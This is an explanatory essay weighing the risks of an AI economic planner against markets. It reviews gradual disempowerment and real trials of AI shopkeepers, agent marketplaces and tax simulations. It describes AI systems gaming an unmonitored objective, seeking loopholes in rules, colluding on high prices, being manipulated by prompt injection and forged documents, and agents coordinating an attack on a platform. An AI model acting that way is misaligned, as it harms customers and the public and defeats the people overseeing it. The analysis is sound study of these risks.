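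AI could weaken both kinds of control even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks and none tries to seize power. Suppose one bakery replaces its staff with machines and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to do the same or lose their customers. As this spreads, people earn a smaller share of national income, so they buy a smaller share of what firms sell, and more firms find it worthwhile to serve other firms instead. The government then gets most of its taxes from companies that own AI. This makes it more like a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources and has less reason to keep its citizens content. Laws that might slow the process lag behind the technology.

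People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share falls from all of it to a fifth. People now have 200, so they can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if the price of land rises in step with total income, they can afford only a fifth as much land as before. Disempowerment becomes absolute if they can no longer pay for basic needs. A market gives buyers weight according to their wealth, as it did with Ann and Ben, even when the biggest spenders aren't people.

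In his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander takes a similar idea to its limit. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The firm replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. The economy could keep growing by all the usual measures without serving any human need.

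Alexander also describes how a small loop of this kind might form. One company makes mining robots from steel and trades them for more steel, and another uses the robots to produce steel and trades it for more robots. If each robot takes a tonne of steel to build and produces two tonnes before it wears out, one robot becomes about a million after 20 rounds, whether or not anyone wants steel.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should end with something a person wants. People should also be the final owners, however many funds stand between them and a firm. But he worries that a long chain could distort what people want. If each of 100 companies passed on 99 per cent of what its customer wanted, only about 37 per cent of the original want would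 remain at the end. He doesn't expect the future to look like this, mainly because he thinks a superintelligence would transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around AI.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, also bases its main argument on ownership. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AIs earned anything, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. The author concludes that the more likely danger is that a small group of owners and officials would hold nearly all the power. He or she guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong aims, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AIs that do what their developers want.

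But David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that kings began by owning everything and ended up as figureheads with a very small share of the surplus. Owners can evidently lose what they own over time. Kings lost out to other people who wanted wealth and power for themselves, though, so the example is most convincing if AIs, or whoever manages them, want these things too.

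Even if a small group of people kept their power, the outcome would be bad for everyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme case in which AI ends the mutual dependence of capital and labour, leaving elites with no incentive to support public education or a basic income. Unless voters had already secured the tax on AI earnings, it would depend on the goodwill of people who no longer needed those it supported.

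*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but that societies very rarely unite in this way. The post says the paper gives no good argument that AIs would collude against humans, especially AIs from rival countries. It also predicts that ownership of AI will stay fairly widespread, because people are already copying models such as DeepSeek's for very little money. The post may be right about collusion, but the mechanism in the paper doesn't require any. The bakeries that replaced their staff were competing with each other. A lone individual is also safe today partly because others can gain by hiring them or selling to them, and AI might remove that protection.

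Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the paper underestimates resistance. In the paper's scenario, each loss of influence leads to further losses and meets very little resistance. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would probably have to come early.

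An AI planner that needs nobody's work is therefore more worrying than today's market. But if private firms automate everything, the market won't need people's work either, and people without money will count for nothing in it. A planner with an objective function like Max's would at least count them. Kulveit and colleagues were writing about AIs spread through existing institutions, so applying their argument to a single planner extends it. The argument applies at least as much to an automated market.

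### Work that people can divide

Markets and companies do best at work that can be divided among many people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. A company also can't think faster than the people in it.

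AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, explains this using Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective one combines many minds, and a quality one has better thoughts. Companies come closest to the collective kind. Ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have come up with general relativity, as Einstein did.

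The more people you ask for ideas, the less each extra person helps. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The better of two people's ideas will score about 106 on average, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132. These figures assume that people's ideas are unrelated and that the group can recognise the best one. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator at first took one of its strongest moves for a mistake, and a committee of experts might well have rejected it.

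Arbital also mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then considered the world's best player, played anyone who wanted to join online. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They discussed each position and played the move that got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The World, as the crowd was known, put up a much better fight than the online voters Anatoly Karpov beat easily in 1996. Organisation probably helped. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion and one of four official advisers, kept a single, regularly updated analysis of other players' suggestions and objections. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. A commenter on the AISafety.info article thinks clever enough organisation might even let people match the depth or speed of a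 greater mind. The game only weakly supports this, since the World still lost to one man.

The game is also weak evidence about markets, because the World voted on its moves. Kasparov's win is better evidence about the limits of committees and electorates. The World had to agree on one move, so a brilliant suggestion that only ten voters understood would have failed. In a market, ten people who believe in a new alloy can buy some and try it, and others can copy them if it works. They can also risk more money if they are more confident, whereas the chess players could only vote and lost nothing if they were wrong.

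Much of the work of running an economy can be divided into small problems that people can solve separately. When tin became scarce, for example, the toymaker, the cannery and the mines each had their own problem to solve. A market is likely to do worse when many things have to change together, such as when a country replaces its power stations, its cables and the cars that will depend on them. An AI that could think through the whole problem might do far better.

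The same ability could help an AI mislead the people supervising it, which a market can't set out to do. Companies can try to mislead their supervisors, but Arbital notes that a company's strategy is often worse than its cleverest employee could have devised. Greater ability therefore makes an AI planner more useful if it has the right aims, but also more dangerous if it has the wrong ones. People have coped with companies, but that doesn't mean they could cope with such a planner, as Alexander's 2018 comparison of stars and power plants also suggests.

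### Mistakes that happen everywhere at once

Suppose each of a city's 100 bakeries has a 1 per cent chance each day of ruining its bread, and they fail for unrelated reasons. On average one fails each day, and its customers buy their bread elsewhere. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose one AI runs all the bakeries and has a 1 per cent chance each day of making a mistake that ruins every loaf. The average amount of ruined bread is the same, but the city has no bread about one day in a hundred. If the AI made mistakes a hundred times less often, this would still happen about once every 27 years.

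Rival firms can fail together too, as banks did in 2008 after many had made similar bets on mortgages. Carvalho thinks a few AI companies could control much of the world's supply of cognitive labour. If so, a hundred competing bakeries might all rent the same model and make the same mistakes.

An AI in control also needn't be a single mind, since current AI can run as many interacting agents. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A planner made of many agents might catch errors that one agent would miss. But if the agents are all copies of the same model, they may all miss the same errors.

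Speed makes mistakes harder to stop. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that accidentally pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Suppose one program always charges 30 per cent more than the other, which always raises its price to match. A $100 price passes $20 million after 47 rounds, which takes nearly seven weeks if the programs adjust once a day but less than a minute if they adjust every second. Nobody had to buy the book, but if a planner made the same mistake with flour, bakers would have no other supplier.

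Speed can also help fix problems. An AI that detected bad flour could warn every bakery within seconds, while news might take days to spread between rival firms. But this works only if the AI recognises the problem. A single fast controller is therefore more worrying than a market, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Several independent AIs would be less worrying, though the economy would then start to look like a market again.

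### Who would correct it?

A bakery that sells stale bread loses customers and eventually goes bankrupt, and someone with better bread can take over the shop. The rules that govern this process took centuries to develop. England's first bankruptcy law, in 1542, treated debtors as offenders, and bankrupts who cooperated could not clear their debts until the early eighteenth century. Competition law, safety rules and deposit insurance came later, often after something had gone badly wrong.

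An AI planner would need substitutes for bankruptcy, competition and the entry of new firms. It can't go bankrupt if it controls the money, so somebody else would have to measure its results and have the power to replace it. A country could leave some regions to the market for comparison. It could also run several planners and let people move between them, which would partly replace the entry of new firms. But moving to another region is much harder than switching bakeries.

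The law controls companies partly by threatening the people who run them. As Arbital notes, a chief executive who breaks the law for a company takes a personal risk but gets only part of the benefit. An AI has no private interest to threaten unless somebody gives it one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a company-like legal form for AIs with assets and a human owner. A court could presumably make an A-corp pay for harm out of its assets, and one that did enough harm would go out of business. This might work for thousands of small AI agents, but if one planner controlled all of a country's assets, a fine would only move money around inside the plan. The paper also considers the objection that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment, and says some of the remedies will have to be political.

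Carvalho similarly recommends changes to political institutions, along with competition policy. Competition policy could stop a few AI companies from taking over the market, but it is little help against a planner that is meant to be a monopoly.

In one respect, a planner might be easier to correct than the automated firms Alexander imagines. His example is a ride-sharing app that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a reward to anyone who lends it the computing power to run. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running. An official planner would run on known computers and have a budget and a legal mandate, all of which a legislature could take away.

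Much depends on how long people have to act. Danzig expects people to have less time to respond to accidents with machines than regulators had with markets. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is more optimistic, because a slow loss of control would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. But reversing course could get harder with time. After 20 years of AI planning, few people might still know how to run a flour mill or a wholesale market.

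*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. An off switch for an AI planner would not be a realistic means if the country couldn't feed itself after using it. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a country whose planner failed might still be able to buy food from neighbours with working markets.

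Markets have ways to correct mistakes, though they are slow and incomplete. Nobody has tested substitutes for them on a whole economy, which is at present a strong reason to worry more about an AI planner than about a market.

### Aims that people can write down

People can tell an AI to count harms that have no price, whereas with a market they have to tax or regulate each harm separately. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if an AI's aims really matched human interests, it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control.

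Writing an aim down doesn't guarantee that a trained system will adopt it. Developers train a system by rewarding good results, and it may learn any aim that earns the reward. Suppose they train an AI to manage the bakery's night lorries, and reward it for profit minus the lost sleep that microphones detect. In the training simulation, every street has a microphone. An AI that aims to protect people's sleep will run three lorries, and so will one that aims only to limit what the microphones detect, so developers can't tell the two apart by testing them in that simulation.

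In the real city, some streets have no microphones. The first AI still runs three lorries, makes a profit of 27 and does 9 of harm, so its score is 18. The second AI sends six lorries down the streets without microphones. It makes a profit of 36 and does 36 of harm, so the city as a whole gains nothing. But the microphones detect none of the harm, so its score is 36, twice the first AI's.

A market would also ignore the neighbours' sleep, but anyone who studied its prices could see the omission. The AI's written objective includes sleep and the records show no problem, so people may take longer to find the mistake. A company's real aims can also differ from its official ones, but a court can read its minutes and question its directors. An AI's aims depend on an enormous set of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

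Adding rules may not fix the problem. Alexander warns that an AI whose goal conflicts with a rule will look for loopholes, and that a clever enough AI will always find one. The alternative is to make avoiding the harm part of the goal, but then the AI has to learn the right goal, which the AI with the lorries failed to do.

Kulveit and colleagues add that things can go wrong even if every AI follows its instructions. A landlord's AI might raise rents and a bakery's AI might cut wages, each serving its owner well, until the bakery's staff could no longer afford to live nearby. A single planner has an advantage over many separate AIs because it could weigh rents against wages. An explicit aim therefore makes an AI planner less worrying than a market, provided people can check what it has actually learned.

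| Difference | Market | Corporation | AI planner | Planner compared with today's market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people | Needs workers and buyers, though automation could change this | Needs staff, customers and owners | Might need nobody's work or money | More worrying |
| Ability | Good at problems that people can solve in parts | Good at divisible work, otherwise close to its best people | Could also be good at work that people can't divide | More useful with the right aims, more dangerous with the wrong ones |
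| Unity and speed | Firms often make separate mistakes, mostly at human speed | Most mistakes stay within one firm | Could make the same mistake everywhere within seconds | More worrying, unless several independent AIs share control |
| Correction | Bankruptcy, new rivals and regulation | The same, plus penalties for managers | Would need substitutes that nobody has tested on a whole economy | More worrying |
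| Explicit aims | Has none, so harms without a price need separate laws | Has aims that courts can partly discover | Can count harms without a price, but may learn a different aim | Less worrying if people can check its aims |

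## What have trials of AI in economic roles shown?

No AI has run a national economy. Companies, researchers and one government have tried AI in smaller roles, including shopkeeper, buyer, seller, tax-setter and procurement minister. These trials can show how well an AI does a particular job and how it goes wrong, but not whether it could work out what steel is worth without a market. In each, the AI either relied on existing market prices or worked in a made-up economy, as the planner in Fernández Salguero's simulation did. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may avoid failures caused by lack of skill, but those caused by bad incentives or weak supervision are more likely to last.

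### A shop in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model it had developed, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the trial, which it set up with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The model, which they called Claudius, was instructed to make a profit on products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces some of the instructions. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, played the part of the wholesaler.

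Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but the value of its business fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers, so it would lose money on any product that cost it more than about three quarters of the list price. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. At one point Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

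Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but it thought better tools and models could fix most of the problems. In December 2025 it reported that this had largely happened. Loss-making weeks had become rare, and there were now shops in New York and London. Claudius could see what each item had cost, and it had an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Seymour cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two also exchanged late-night messages about eternal transcendence. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

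People could still trick Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes manipulation and legal problems as significant obstacles even after the shop became profitable. Claudius was willing to agree to a fixed price for onions months in advance, until someone pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested another of the machines in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away its stock and used forged documents to bypass its boss, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

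The trial provides little evidence about the knowledge problem, because Claudius could look up what a soft drink cost and its customers told it what they wanted. It had more trouble with people who gained by misleading it, as Parson's Max would with the dishonest baker. The damage was small because Claudius had little money and because a bad price for tungsten cubes in one office has no effect on what anyone else pays for them. Neither of these would limit the damage from an AI that set the price of tungsten for a whole country.

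### Agents that take the first offer

The office shop's customers were people. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft Research, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In the main experiments, 100 invented customers wanted meals or home repairs from 300 invented businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. The researchers decided in advance what each customer wanted and how much it was worth to them, so they could measure how much customers gained after subtracting the price.

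The best models came close to the highest possible gain, but only when the search had already picked out suitable businesses. They did worse as the number of search results grew. With GPT-5, the customers' total gain fell from about 2,000 to 1,400. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. Suppose two roofers can each do a job at a cost of 600. One replies in a second and asks for 900, and the other replies in a minute and asks for 700. If an agent takes the first offer, its customer pays 200 more than if it had waited and compared. The cheaper roofer would then do better to buy faster software and raise her price to 900 than to cut it further.

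Some businesses in the experiments cheated by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding commands in their messages for the customer's agent to obey, a trick known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted everything the researchers tried, but GPT-4o and two smaller models could be manipulated into sending all their payments to the cheats. A household's protection therefore depended heavily on which model it used, and few households could judge how well a model resists manipulation.

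Better models will probably be harder to fool. Changing the marketplace's rules might reduce the bias towards first offers more than using a cleverer agent would. The marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together, which would remove the reward for speed. Gode and Sunder's random traders also owed much of their success to the rules of the auction.

### High prices without an agreement

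AI agents that sell can do harm even if nobody cheats. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each copy received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The copies could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

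Each unit cost 1 to make. In theory, two firms considering only the current round would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, while one owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The copies settled on prices well above the competitive price, which raised their profits. Copies told not to undermine long-run profit charged more than copies told that a lower price usually sells more, but both groups charged more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to concerns about price wars, which often appeared in the notes.

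The threat of a price war can keep prices high if rivals respond quickly. Suppose two bakeries share 100 customers a day, who each buy one loaf from the cheaper bakery. A loaf costs 1 to make. If both charge 3, each sells 50 loaves and makes 100 a day. A bakery that cuts its price to 2.80 sells all 100 loaves and makes 180 a day, until its rival retaliates and both end up charging 1.20 and making 10. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, the price cut brings in an extra 2,400, and about 27 days of the price war would cancel that gain. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the price cut brings in almost nothing extra, so neither bakery has a reason to try it and the price stays at 3.

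Gode and Sunder's random traders could not have done this, because they had no memory and could not threaten or reward anyone. Smarter traders can therefore leave customers worse off than random ones.

Much simpler learning programs have also reached high prices without communicating, according to earlier research reviewed in *Institutional AI* (2026). The paper also describes another experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the products between them, again without talking to each other, and notes that software already sets many prices on Amazon. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some of the best evidence from a real market at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software.

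The experiment with GPT-4 had only two firms, both using the same model. More rivals usually make high prices harder to sustain, and a new bakery could open and charge 2. Firms may also use different models, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines. Competition among sellers therefore still matters, but we can't assume it works as it did when people set the prices.

This is a problem for the idea that we can avoid the risks of an AI planner by adding AI to markets instead. The argument against replacing markets relies on prices conveying knowledge. Pricing software could distort the price of tin as badly as the company that bought all the mines did, even if the mines had separate owners. That distortion would also be harder to prosecute, because competition law mostly forbids agreements, and these programs can distort prices without one.

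*Institutional AI* compares two other ways regulators could curb collusion, using simulated markets where AI models decide how much each firm sells. Telling the models not to collude made no reliable difference. A system that watched for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, but still let the firms choose how much to sell, cut the share of runs with severe collusion from half to about 6 per cent.

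### Taxes in a toy economy

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard published in *Science Advances* in 2022, is the best-known attempt to let an AI set policy. It predates the use of language models as economic agents. In its main simulation, a few workers moved around a small map, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. They differed in skill, and each learned by trial and error how to earn more without working too hard. An AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and divided the revenue equally among the workers. It also learned by trial and error while the workers adapted to its taxes.

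One of the planner's objective functions was equality multiplied by total income:

score = (1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × total income

Here N is the number of people and G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income. If Ann has an income of 180 and Ben has 20, G is 0.4, so equality is 0.2 and the score is 40. Suppose a tax on Ann leaves her with 100 and Ben with 60, but makes her work less. Total income falls from 200 to 160, but G falls to 0.125, equality rises to 0.75, and the score triples to 120. A government that cared only about total income would reject this tax.

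Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner's taxes scored about 16 per cent higher than taxes based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some simulated workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes, and the planner had to adapt, which makes the simulation more realistic than a model in which nobody reacts to a tax. But the planner could rerun its economy many times with different taxes, which a real finance ministry can't do, and the simulated workers didn't emigrate, lobby or vote.

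The group later applied the method to a simulation of American states' lockdowns and federal subsidies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues published the *LLM Economist*, in which language models play taxpayers with backgrounds based on US census data, and another language model proposes the tax rates. This makes the taxpayers more varied, but their responses to a tax are still a model's guesses about how real people would respond. No government appears to have adopted a tax schedule from either project.

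The method seems most useful for giving advice. A legislature could use it to work out the taxes that follow from several objective functions, try the most promising ones in one region, and change them if people reacted differently than the simulation predicted. The legislature would still have to decide how much weight to give equality.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and deal with public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* quotes his promise to make public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption".

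Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Its new title gave it little power. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, a decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reported that Diella had no staff or budget of its own and that its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. The opposition had asked the Constitutional Court to settle who should answer for any decisions Diella made.

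So Diella does not appear to have awarded any contracts. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government credits it with more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents in services to citizens. These services may well have saved people time, and perhaps some bribes, but they don't show whether an AI can choose fairly between bidders.

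Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders and that no court has convicted anyone.

The government's current plan is more modest than its original promise. On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will soon join Diella in procurement (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). He says that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that this differs from the original idea (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). The AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business (Albeu,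 *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama still dreams of a process that AI carries out from start to finish, but he calls it complicated and says that people are still working on it (24 Orë, *Rama*).

An AI that nobody could bribe would not be enough to keep tenders honest. Suppose an official wants his cousin's bakery to supply the town's schools, so he writes into the tender that the ovens must be within two kilometres of the town hall. If only the cousin qualifies, an AI that scores every bid perfectly will choose him. Parson worried that people would try to capture Max's objective function, and in procurement they can do this one contract at a time. Manual checks would help only if the checkers can also question how officials wrote the tender.

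### AI inside markets and institutions

The AI in the tax simulation was the only one in these trials with anything like a planner's powers over an economy, and even there the workers traded with each other. Claudius bought from a wholesaler and sold to customers who could choose not to buy. The practical question may therefore be how to combine AI with markets and governments, rather than whether to replace one with another.

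In the bread trade, for example, bakeries could use AI to forecast how many loaves they will sell, and still set their own prices. A competition authority could use another AI to look for prices that stay suspiciously high. A third AI could estimate how much sleep the neighbours lose because of night lorries, and a legislature could decide whether to tax the lorries. Bakers would still learn from each other's experiments, and if the estimate of lost sleep was wrong, the legislature could change the tax without shutting down the bakeries.

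A mixture like this would need more supervision than a market of people, because agents can be fooled and pricing programs can settle on high prices. It might also be unstable, because competition could push firms to hand more and more decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Trials that last a month in one office, or a few hundred rounds between two simulated firms, are too short to show how far that would go.
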